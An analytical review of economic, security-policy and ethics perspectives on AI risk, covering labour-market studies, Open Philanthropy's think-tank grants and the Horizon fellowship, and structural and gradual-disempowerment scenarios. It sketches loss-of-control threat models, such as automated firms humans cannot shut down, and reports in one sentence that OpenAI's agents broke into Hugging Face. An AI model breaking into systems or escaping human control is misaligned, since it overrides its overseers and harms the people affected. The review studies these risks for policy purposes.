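Economists could approach the question of power through wages, a more familiar subject for them. An employer pays a worker partly because production would suffer if the worker left. Suppose a firm earns 100 with a worker and 20 without, and the worker could earn 30 elsewhere. Together they earn 50 more than they would apart, and if they split that gain equally, the wage is 30 + 25 = 55. Now suppose AI lets the firm earn 60 without the worker. The gain from working together falls to 10 and the wage to 35, although the worker is as productive as before. If AI lets the firm earn more than 70 without the worker, it has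 no reason to employ the worker.

A similar argument applies to politics. Workers can pressure governments partly because governments need the taxes on their wages and because a general strike stops the economy. Both kinds of pressure weaken if AI produces most of the income and keeps factories running. Some AI researchers include this worry under gradual disempowerment. Citizens of a democracy would still have votes, so the argument is strongest for countries where elections are already insecure.

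The NBER volume contains models of several steps in this argument. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, while labour's share of income approaches zero. That share can shrink without wages falling. If workers earn 60 out of a total income of 100, and total income then grows to 1,000 while wages stay the same, labour's share drops from 60% to 6%. Workers could live as well as before but have far less influence over what the economy produces.

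Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that high fixed costs and advantages in data favour a few large AI providers, which can charge high prices. In countries that import AI, workers may then lose their jobs and find that their money buys less, so AI can leave the country poorer even when it raises productivity.

Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig consider how AI could shift control inside and outside firms. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because they can't gather the local knowledge scattered among millions of people. For example, a plant manager who alone knows how an old machine behaves has to be trusted with decisions about it. If sensors and AI capture that knowledge, headquarters can decide instead. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that centralised decisions could then become more efficient than markets, and warn that this could concentrate power.

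Some other studies in the volume point towards concentration, but Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock and Eduard Talamàs argue that big companies lose part of their advantage when any start-up can rent expert intelligence. Their disagreement with Athey and Scott Morton depends partly on whether AI providers compete hard enough to keep the rental price low.

Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose that governments replace lost wage-tax revenue by taxing consumption first and later the AI systems themselves. Such taxes could keep citizens comfortable. They do less to address the political half of the argument, because someone would still have to make the owners of AI pay, and by then citizens would have lost some of the leverage they used to win earlier taxes and benefits.

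### The 19% gap among young workers

All of this concerns a future economy. Economists have turned to employment records for evidence about present AI. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford researchers first released in August 2025 and revised a year later.

They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many tasks a language model could affect, and compared the groups' employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

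Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

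Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer also widens the gap without ever being unemployed, because the less exposed occupations gain a worker whom the more exposed ones would have had. Switching probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while employment in every older age group grew.

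Two details make AI a plausible cause. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from people leaving. It was also concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself, judging by records of how people use Claude. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the estimated risk of claiming unemployment benefits began rising in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. The US Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates eight months before the release. Once they accounted for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. In millions of LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered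 exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this decline also began before the release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates. They also note that by November 2022 exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position, so the later fall isn't just the end of a pandemic boom.

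The two teams are partly measuring different people. A firm that stops hiring graduates generates no benefit claims, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues added the LinkedIn profiles for this reason, but the job start dates in those end in December 2024. Their data are good evidence that the trouble began before chatbots, but weaker evidence about why the Stanford gap grew in 2025 and 2026.

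Remote work is another possible explanation. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which accounting for remote work considerably weakens the apparent effect of AI in some settings, though the Stanford gap remains after a similar check. It also cites studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. Two national studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from Denmark and the United States, found no clear link between AI and total employment. This agrees with the Stanford finding for the whole economy and is compatible with the one about young workers, who are a small part of the total.

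The Stanford team cautions that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They add that ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, they say they can't yet tell how much of the change AI has caused. Higher interest rates probably started the change and AI has probably contributed since, but how much is unknown.

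### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR. The first three had edited the NBER volume, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first signatories. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Daron Acemoglu, Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

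The statement begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It could bring risks such as "large-scale job displacement" and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

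Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed the broad agreement on the economists' statement to its tight and vague wording. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. He is right that the statement names no policy. Acemoglu defended steering AI, arguing that companies pursuing human-level AI are already steering it towards "displacing humans from meaningful work".

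On its own, the statement is poor evidence that economists have come to worry about catastrophe. The only risk it names is job displacement, which economists have studied for generations, and it mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. People could sign it whether they worry about extinction or consider it science fiction. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned of catastrophe, signed it, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signatures mostly show economists extending their own subject to a much more powerful technology.

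A smaller group of economists has gone further. Jones put a price on avoiding extinction, Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms that risk a shared disaster, and the 2025 research agenda includes safety. Korinek and Cunningham took posts at organisations that build or test AI. These economists applied their existing methods to a new question. Jones did so in response to what AI developers said about their own product.

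### Sudden change, loss of control and war

Employment data record changes only after they have happened. This delay is tolerable if AI spreads slowly enough for economists to notice a problem among 22-year-olds before it reaches everyone else. The data are much less useful if AI systems learn to do most office work within a year or two, because nothing in the payroll records since 2021 resembles such a change. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* acknowledges that economists' forecasts have a mixed record even in ordinary times. Economists at the 2025 conference avoided the forecasting problem by assuming that transformative AI had arrived, which let them study the new economy without having to show how society reached it safely.

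Jones's models represent loss of control as a single number. He can calculate what avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth, but he can't use growth theory to determine whether the risk is 1% or 20%, or which safety research would lower it. For that he relied on outside sources, including a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He then chose a lower number to be conservative. His recommended budget still depends on the researchers' estimates, so it would be badly wrong if they were.

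Violence is even harder to fit into these economic models. The firm and the worker in the wage example bargain, and neither can seize what the other has. Jones's society has no neighbours that could attack it to stop it from pulling ahead. An economist could estimate how much growth each side loses to export controls on AI chips, but whether the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely depends on how leaders in Beijing and Washington read each other's intentions.

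## Grant and staffing records of national security think tanks

The think tanks that advise the American government on national security routinely assess the intentions of leaders in Beijing and Washington. Several of them have taken up AI since 2019, and Open Philanthropy provided much of the money. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose own foundation is Good Ventures.

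The funder's staff began working on AI safety in 2015. In 2016 they estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They were unsure which policies would help, so they concentrated on building institutions and training people. Their records sometimes include their reasons for backing one kind of expert over another.

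### Grants and gifts from 2019 to 2025

The table lists 18 awards to five institutions: CSET, RAND, Stanford's international security centre (CISAC), and two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | CSET | Launch a think tank on security and emerging technology |
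| January 2021 | $8 million | CSET | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | CSET | General support |
| Not given | $24,350 | CNAS | Plan possible projects on AI governance |
| 2020 | $116,744 | CNAS | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | CNAS | Working group on the risks of military AI |
| By April 2024 | $5.15 million over three years | CNAS | AI policy and governance |
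| September 2020 | $67,000 | CISAC | Plan projects on AI accident risk and technology competition |
| After September 2020 | $365,361 | CISAC | Study scenarios about AI and strategic stability |
| September 2020 | $118,307 | CSIS | Plan projects on AI accident risk and technology competition |
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | RAND | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| Probably May 2023 | $14 million | RAND | Biosecurity research and training |
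| October 2023 | $10.5 million | RAND | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | RAND | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | RAND | Several initiatives on emerging technology |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | RAND | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
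| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | RAND | Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

The awards add up to about $164 million, of which CSET received 62%. A few of the dates are inferences. Open Philanthropy lists the $5 million gift to RAND without a date, but it is almost certainly the July support that Good Ventures says preceded the August 2024 gift in *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Open Philanthropy lists the biosecurity gift as $14 million, also without a date, while Politico reported $10 million in May 2023, so the funder may have increased the gift later. The dates of the 2021 working group and the Canary gift come from Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces grant records.

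### Why Open Philanthropy backed security experts

Open Philanthropy explained its largest award in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected officials to face more decisions about AI, and thought good advice could make AI less dangerous. It also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national security officials often concentrate too much on having better technology than their rivals. Danzig argued in *Technology Roulette* that superiority isn't the same as security, because it doesn't reduce accidents or deal with "emergent effects", which are properties of a whole system that can't be found in any single part. He gave the First World War as an example of such an effect.

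Open Philanthropy counted accidents and emergent effects, such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, among the most important risks from advanced AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published the term "structural risks" for such effects a month later, and also used the First World War as an example.

Open Philanthropy's framing of the problem therefore affected which profession it funded, but not quite in the way Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. They valued social scientists for understanding structural causes, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted advisers whom security officials would listen to, because it thought those officials could make the risks much worse. Before making the grant, it asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Jason Matheny, who would run CSET, and concluded that they considered him credible.

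Part of the framing also came from the security profession. Danzig, a security insider, made his argument to his own colleagues in a report for CNAS, and Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about the report.

Most of the founding staff came from government or security research. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology, working from published sources. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon, and Ben Buchanan had written a book on how the security dilemma applies to hacking. Helen Toner, who later co-wrote the brief on AI accidents, had worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted to bring in historians, but Open Philanthropy described no one on the founding team as one.

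Open Philanthropy worried that drawing attention to AI and security could bring regulation too early and do harm. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

### The wording of the later awards

In September 2020 the funder paid CISAC and CSIS to plan projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technology competition". Open Philanthropy confirms the CISAC grant, and Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* records the CSIS grant. The quoted phrase combines the accident and structural framings. According to the 2019 account, people who worry about accidents turn to engineers, but this funder turned to scholars of international security because it suspected that competition would make accidents more likely.

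Open Philanthropy described CISAC's next grant as funding for studying hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability, a situation in which no nuclear power has much reason to strike first. The description no longer used the word "accident", and CISAC might have chosen this subject under any framing of AI risk.

The CNAS working group brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes the group's task as investigating confidence-building measures, which are steps that rival states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. This work also fits the structural framing, though Open Philanthropy didn't use that term.

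The RAND gifts are much harder to classify. Most were for training and for research on "emerging technology and security priorities", which fits any of the three framings. Open Philanthropy left the spending to Matheny, who by then ran RAND, so the stated purposes partly reflect his choices. The wording is also partly boilerplate, since the four purposes listed for the October 2023 gift in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* reappear word for word in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

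Two RAND awards have more specific purposes. The biosecurity gift came from a separate programme on pandemics, and the funder's description doesn't mention AI. According to the wording reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, the Canary gift is for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. These tests can be relevant to both misuse and accidents.

Category names are an unreliable guide to how a grant was framed when it was made. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* labels the 2021 grant "Navigating Transformative AI", but Open Philanthropy had placed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Anyone who sorted old grants by the newer label would misdate the change in language.

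Berger and Oehlsen described the funder's approach shortly before or during its last year under the old name. By then, it was worried about extreme misuse, loss of control over AI agents, and rapid changes that strain institutions and could lead to unintended escalation. These concerns are close to the usual division into accident, misuse and structural risks, but with misalignment in place of the broader accident category.

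### Jason Matheny and Remco Zwetsloot

Matheny worked in global health before directing IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In 2019 he became the founding director of CSET. He then oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. He later became president of RAND, and still held that post in May 2026 (RAND, 2026).

Open Philanthropy made large grants to both institutions under his leadership. When it made the first of these to RAND, it said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. It had written in 2019 that he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, so personal trust explains the choice of RAND at least as well as a framing of AI risk does. CSET still got almost all of its funding from Open Philanthropy in October 2023, after he had left.

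Zwetsloot described his career path in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He became convinced that AI might have a big impact on society while doing a doctorate in political science, mostly on other subjects. He worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, then joined the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped hire staff.

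Many applicants to CSET knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and he considered them risky to hire. It was often easier to teach policy specialists the basics of AI. This suggests a practical reason for the number of security experts at CSET that has little to do with how anyone described AI risk. A think tank that has to brief officials soon after opening will prefer people who already know how to brief them.

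Zwetsloot thought this was a loss, and in 2022 he started a fellowship to bring technical experts into government. He had co-written an essay calling for more social scientists to work on AI, but the fellowship was mainly for people with backgrounds in AI and biotechnology. The two aims are compatible, because a research field can lack social scientists while Congress lacks engineers.

### The Horizon fellowship

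Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class of a fellowship programme that then became an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks. They and possible hosts then choose each other, and Horizon funds the fellows for a year or two at a government office or think tank. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

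The arrangement appeals to congressional offices because they get an expert without having to pay for one. An office can accept a fellow without sharing the funder's view of AI risk or having a view of its own. Some hosts later hire their fellows permanently, as the Senate Commerce Committee did.

The fellowship has grown quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in federal departments and the White House. In July 2026, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* advertised places for the following year and access to a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni.

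It is unclear how much Horizon still depends on its first funder. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Horizon received about $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million (39%) from Good Ventures. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, which pass on money from donors the filings don't name, so any one donor's share could be higher than these records show.

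### Politico's investigation and the replies

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

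Critics accused the network of putting distant dangers ahead of present harms. Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the critique of the 2016 accident vocabulary, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He argued that Congress pays attention to technology only briefly, so time spent on one danger leaves less for others.

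RAND replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. CSET said it chose its own research, including work on present harms. Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. He gave auditing AI tools for equity as an example of fellows' work.

The records only partly support these replies. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts. It also said that it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the stated criterion was weaker than a test of belief. Berger and Oehlsen were later open about the funder's priorities, writing that it often finds proposed rules on smaller-scale harms too restrictive.

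The grant records also gave evidence that the funder wasn't paying for agreement. It had supported a group that found language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and it had also supported RAND, whose trial of attack plans suggested otherwise.

The other main criticism was that the network favoured large companies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI, and Raji argued that only a few could meet the requirements. If a licence cost $5 million a year in tests and legal fees, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

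Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models, so start-ups with less dangerous systems would avoid the cost and gain an advantage. Both arguments can be right, because a licensing requirement could help start-ups that don't build the most advanced models while protecting the leading companies from those that want to catch up.

AI companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to require licences, but Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Their disagreement is evidence against the idea that licensing was simply the industry's plan.

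The connections between the think tanks, their funder and AI companies were close enough to justify concern. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the CSET grant and recommended several of the RAND gifts, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic in September 2023. Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy, Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny. These answers address personal profit, but someone who helps oversee a company while funding or leading research on how to regulate it could still have divided loyalties.

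Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted a stricter rule that would bar fellows from working on subjects where their funder has policy interests. That would rule out most of the work of an AI fellowship funded by people worried about AI. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows came from, which would be much easier to adopt. Zwetsloot agreed that government should have its own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. His point has some force, since five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

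### Coefficient Giving and the disputes of 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and was moving from one main partner to several major donors. Outsiders may find its future grants harder to interpret, because they will be less able to tell from its name whose money it is giving.

Coefficient Giving's grantees are still involved in disputes about AI companies. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the organization, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Much of the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. A funder that relies on those sales has reason to want the companies scrutinized, but also to want their shares to do well.

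The complaint about hidden influence has also continued. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. In *The Flood*, Leicht supports more political money for AI safety but thinks that only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive it and that spending through so few would provoke a backlash.

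Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is more than all the awards in the table, which cover almost seven years. Election money and research grants work differently, but the election spending is a more direct case of company influence than the fellowships.

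### Effects on research and policy

A grant record shows who received the money, but a historian of the field also needs to know what the recipient would have done without it. If RAND had planned to spend $4 million of its own money on AI research, but moved it to another subject after receiving a $10 million gift for AI research, the gift would have increased spending on AI research by only $6 million.

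In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 to study marijuana legalisation in Vermont. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains that state law required a report anyway, that officials had found only $20,000 for it, and that without the grant cheaper and presumably less experienced researchers would have written it. The short public descriptions of the RAND gifts since 2023 don't estimate what would have happened without them.

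The effect on research is clearest at CSET, because the 2019 grant paid for its launch. The evidence for RAND is less direct. RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be too big, complex or new for its clients. A funding note in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures among the donors to RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI. Their money therefore helped support research on a structural subject, though RAND might have found another donor. RAND also published its trial of attack plans and its report on protecting model weights in the year after the first gift, but the gift descriptions mention neither.

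Effects on policy are even harder to trace. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. He was in a position to know, but he was also RAND's head describing its success to his own staff, and an analysis can inform officials without changing their minds.

Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many national security specialists favour chip controls for military reasons, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without a fellow. Comparing offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one would be a better test of the fellows' influence than any single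 bill.

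## Arguments for structural risk as common ground with AI ethics

Deborah Raji told Politico in 2023 that lawmakers might neglect bias and privacy for more distant dangers. The complaint was already several years old. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Structural risk seemed like a way to resolve this dispute, because AI ethics researchers already traced harm to institutions, markets and unequal power. If a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants, they ask why the employer bought it, who profits from it and why the applicants can't appeal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked similar questions about arms races and nuclear deterrence. In both cases, fixing a machine or punishing a culprit may not remove the cause.

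### Bridging near-term and long-term concerns

Earlier proposals for common ground mostly distinguished the two camps by time horizon. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that they unite around their shared interest in AI.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) gave people focused on present harms and people focused on advanced AI reasons to take each other seriously. People worried about advanced AI should care about present issues because the policies, research directions and collaborations that form now could affect the long term. People worried about privacy and bias could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Their argument shows that each group has something to gain, but not that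 the two share the same goals. Someone who thinks a wrongly refused loan matters in itself may not be persuaded by an argument about its long-term importance.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) wanted to replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answers can vary independently. For example, a simple algorithm in use today could make a society permanently more unequal. Sorting research into near-term and long-term makes that possibility easy to overlook.

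They also thought the labels caused misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet.

Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged that clearer language can't settle everything. The most extreme dangers are often the least certain, so researchers have to decide how much speculation to accept. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first may choose to work on social justice regardless of where the extreme risks lie. Still, the proposal had some appeal on the ethics side, where *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, from an institute in Montreal, praised it for giving researchers concrete language for discussing one another's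 work.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a less demanding kind of agreement, borrowed from law, called an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. Such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent.

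They proposed four subjects for agreement: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI disinformation, and restraints on surveillance and manipulation. For example, someone who wants to protect citizens' privacy today could vote for the same surveillance law as someone who fears that a future government could use surveillance tools to impose its values indefinitely.

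Their argument also relies on the premise that experts influence policy more when they act together. They cite the scientists and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, largely agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost a chance to shape policy. A few chosen cases can't show how much unity matters, but the premise is plausible.

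Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement may break down when the technology changes, or cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also noted that it may rest on a principle too vague to require anyone to do anything, such as "responsible AI development".

### Classifying harm by accountability

The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proposed a classification that puts discrimination and extinction under the same heading. In *TASRA* (2023), they ask whose actions led to a harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. These questions form a decision tree, which they modelled on fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering.

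It leads to six types of risk. For the first, in which nobody in particular is responsible, they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The others are effects bigger than the developers expected, effects worse than they expected, developers who don't care, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states.

One of their stories about the first type could come from an ethics paper. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed. Data on the arrests then feeds back into the algorithm and makes its next predictions about these people worse.

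Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way. In a second story, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they can mine, build and ship without human workers or customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect farmland or drinking water, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

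Critch and Russell propose remedies that apply to both stories. Governments would regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs, and institutions would monitor the combined effects of many systems. But the stories differ in who benefits, because employers and police still run things in the first, whereas eventually no human does in the second. An ethics researcher could accept the first story and still doubt that it makes the second any more likely.

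### Catastrophe from accumulated harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that social harms can cause catastrophe. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, on which a superintelligent system causes extinction or permanent collapse in one abrupt event.

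Her example is set in 2040. Faked videos have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

Harms accumulate in this way only if societies repair them more slowly than they occur. Suppose a society's capacity to absorb shocks starts at 100 points, and that AI removes 6 points a year while repairs restore 4. After 20 years only 60 points remain, so a 60-point shock that the society could once have survived would use up all its capacity. If repairs restored 6 points a year, the harms would never accumulate. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate these rates and leaves the critical thresholds to later work.

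She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of covid and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered. She also addresses the objection that such a complex process is unpredictable. She agrees that it is complex and argues that this calls for better monitoring and simulation.

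She would address decisive risks through central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risks through many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. AI ethics researchers would have an obvious role in these bodies because they already study many of the harms the bodies would track.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a collapse or an AI system that seeks power. David Krueger, a co-author, had previously objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse.

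The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. These systems do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, the systems will no longer need them, and people's votes and purchases will also have much less influence. Economists have modelled parts of this argument, including the loss of workers' bargaining power.

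Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and the security forces. A movement that harms its own followers eventually runs short of them, but one that AI systems spread might not need human followers. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it.

People who lose influence in one area are also less able to resist losing it in others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying against limits on automation. People might stay comfortable while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. The paper concedes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

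*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. The criticism seems stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario, since failing markets and power grids would presumably slow AI companies too. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy may thrive while people lose control of it.

### A benefits office as each side would see it

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that stops payments when it suspects fraud. Of 10,000 honest claimants, 9,000 belong to the ethnic majority and 1,000 to a minority. The software wrongly stops payments to 2% of the majority (180 people) and 6% of the minority (60 people).

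An ethics researcher would compare the two rates and look for the cause, which might be records from years when investigators concentrated on minority neighbourhoods. The researcher would also ask whether claimants can challenge a decision. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) surveyed 3,555 research papers and found that work on people's lack of recourse against automated decisions came almost entirely from AI ethics. The researcher might want back payments, a right of appeal and a say for claimants in whether the agency uses such software.

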